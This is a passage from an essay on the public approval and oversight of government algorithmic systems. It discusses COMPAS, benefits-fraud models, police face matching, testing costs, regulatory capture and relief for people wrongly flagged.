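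The agency would then publish its report and seek approval. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments must get the city council's consent before using surveillance technology. The council discusses each proposal at a public meeting and can reject it. State and federal agencies could use the rulemaking process, in which they publish a proposal and respond to comments.

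### Whether supervision can rescue a poor tool

Tatiana Cutts, in *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), gives a further reason to settle these questions before a system is used. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted doubts about COMPAS but expected judges to use their discretion when a score seemed wrong. Cutts thinks this compromise makes no sense, because judges should not override a tool that predicts better than people do, and should not use one that predicts worse until it is fixed.

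Cutts adds a stricter test for predictions about what a person will do. The state should rely on such a prediction only if it is based on the person's own past actions and the person had a fair chance to learn that those actions could count against them. COMPAS can take into account whether a defendant's parents separated. This fails the test even if it makes the predictions more accurate, because the defendant had no control over the separation. Cutts argues that a judge should disregard such a score entirely.

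That is a strong argument about factors that should never count. Her claim about accuracy goes too far, because officials can sometimes improve on an imperfect tool, as the child protection studies suggest. An agency should therefore test officials and the tool together, as Green proposes.

Cutts and Green also disagree about how much outsiders need to see. For software that matches DNA samples, Cutts thinks it is enough to test how often its results are right, without seeing the code. This is reasonable if the test samples resemble those in real cases. For a benefits model, outsiders also need to know its target and data, because a test against past refusals cannot show how well it finds fraud.

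### The evidence an agency would need

A benefits office that tried to satisfy both Green and Yeung and Harkens would need to show roughly the following:

| What the office must show | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| It has the legal power to use the system for this decision | The relevant statute, and an account of who makes the final decision |
| The model's target matches the question the law asks | Tests on cases where investigators established the truth, not just on past refusals |
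| Someone has justified the threshold | The number of mistakes at several thresholds, the harm they do, and who made the choice |
| It does not discriminate unlawfully | Error rates for each group, and the reasons for any difference |
| Human review improves the results | A trial that compares reviewers using the algorithm with the algorithm alone and with staff who do not have it |
| It will notice later faults | A plan to keep checking accuracy and how staff use the system |

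For the face searches they run on stored photographs, the police have not published the evidence on human review.

### Cost and delay

Gathering this evidence takes time and money. Suppose the invented benefits office from earlier sections, which flags 10,000 people a year at its low threshold, wants to know what share of false flags its reviewers catch. The number of false flags it needs in its test is about

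*n* = 1.96² × *c* × (1 − *c*) ÷ *d*²

where *c* is the share it expects reviewers to catch, *d* is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 is the standard figure for 95% confidence. If it expects 80% and accepts a margin of 5 percentage points, it needs about 246 false flags. Since 84% of its flags are false, it would have to test about 293 files. If a reviewer spends two hours on each file and an independent investigator spends another four finding out the truth, the test takes about 1,760 hours.

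That is only about 9% of the 20,000 hours the office would spend each year reviewing all its flagged files at two hours each. But a small council that flagged 300 people a year would spend almost three times as long on the test as on its reviews. The time needed is a weak objection to testing for a national department but a serious one for a small council. Councils that buy the same software could share the testing, although each would still have to check that its own staff used the software well.

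Delay can also do harm. If child protection teams had waited another year for approval to use the score that reduced injuries, more children might have been hurt. An agency can reduce this risk by running a limited trial while it seeks approval, and the trial would also produce the evidence needed for that approval. In an emergency such as the pandemic, a government could approve a system for a few months and require a full review before renewing it. A temporary system can easily become permanent if its approval has no fixed end date.

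### Captured regulators and a public that isn't heard

An approval process can also fail because the people who run it depend on those they are supposed to control. Under Green's proposal, the agency writes the report on its own system, so it has an incentive to choose tests that make the system look good. The supplier may employ the only people who fully understand the software. A city council with no technical staff could find it hard to challenge the agency or the supplier.

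Independent experts would help. Mulligan and Bamberger suggest central teams that many agencies could call on, and cite 18F, a group of technologists inside the US government, as one model. The government closed 18F in 2025, which shows how easily such expertise can be lost. Testers also need the right to publish their findings. The National Physical Laboratory found serious bias in the police's face-matching software, but police chiefs knew about the problem for more than a year before the public did.

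Green admits that getting the public properly involved remains an "open challenge". Companies can pay staff to answer consultations, while someone who works irregular hours and looks after children may never hear about them. Officials may also go ahead despite objections, as Amsterdam did when its Participation Council opposed Smart Check.

Consultation has more influence if officials must answer objections. American courts often check whether an agency responded to the comments on a proposed rule, so one well-argued comment can matter even if few people submit one. British law could impose a similar duty for high-stakes systems.

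Public approval also gives little protection to unpopular minorities. Most voters do not claim benefits or expect the police to stop them, so a majority might accept a system that wrongly flags thousands of people who do. Legislatures have a good claim to choose a system's aims and the balance between its types of error, but courts need to enforce equality and the right to a fair hearing even when a policy is popular.

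### People already harmed

Control over a system's design can protect far more people than reviewing individual cases. If public debate led the invented benefits office to adopt its high threshold, the office would miss more overpayments, but 7,300 honest people would never need to find a payslip or lodge an appeal.

The 1,100 honest people whom the office still flagged would need someone to look at their cases. A better policy next year would come too late to help them pay this month's rent, and court cases about policy are slow. Thompson's settlement with the police came about ten months after officers stopped him, and a court struck down the Arkansas rule two years after the state began using it to cut people's care.

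Temporary protection can shorten the wait for relief. In Arkansas, people got an order against the algorithm before the case ended. A legislature could give everyone similar protection without a lawsuit by requiring a department to keep paying an existing benefit until an official has heard from the claimant and checked the evidence. The department would pay some people who were not entitled to the benefit, and the legislature would have to decide how much of that loss to accept.
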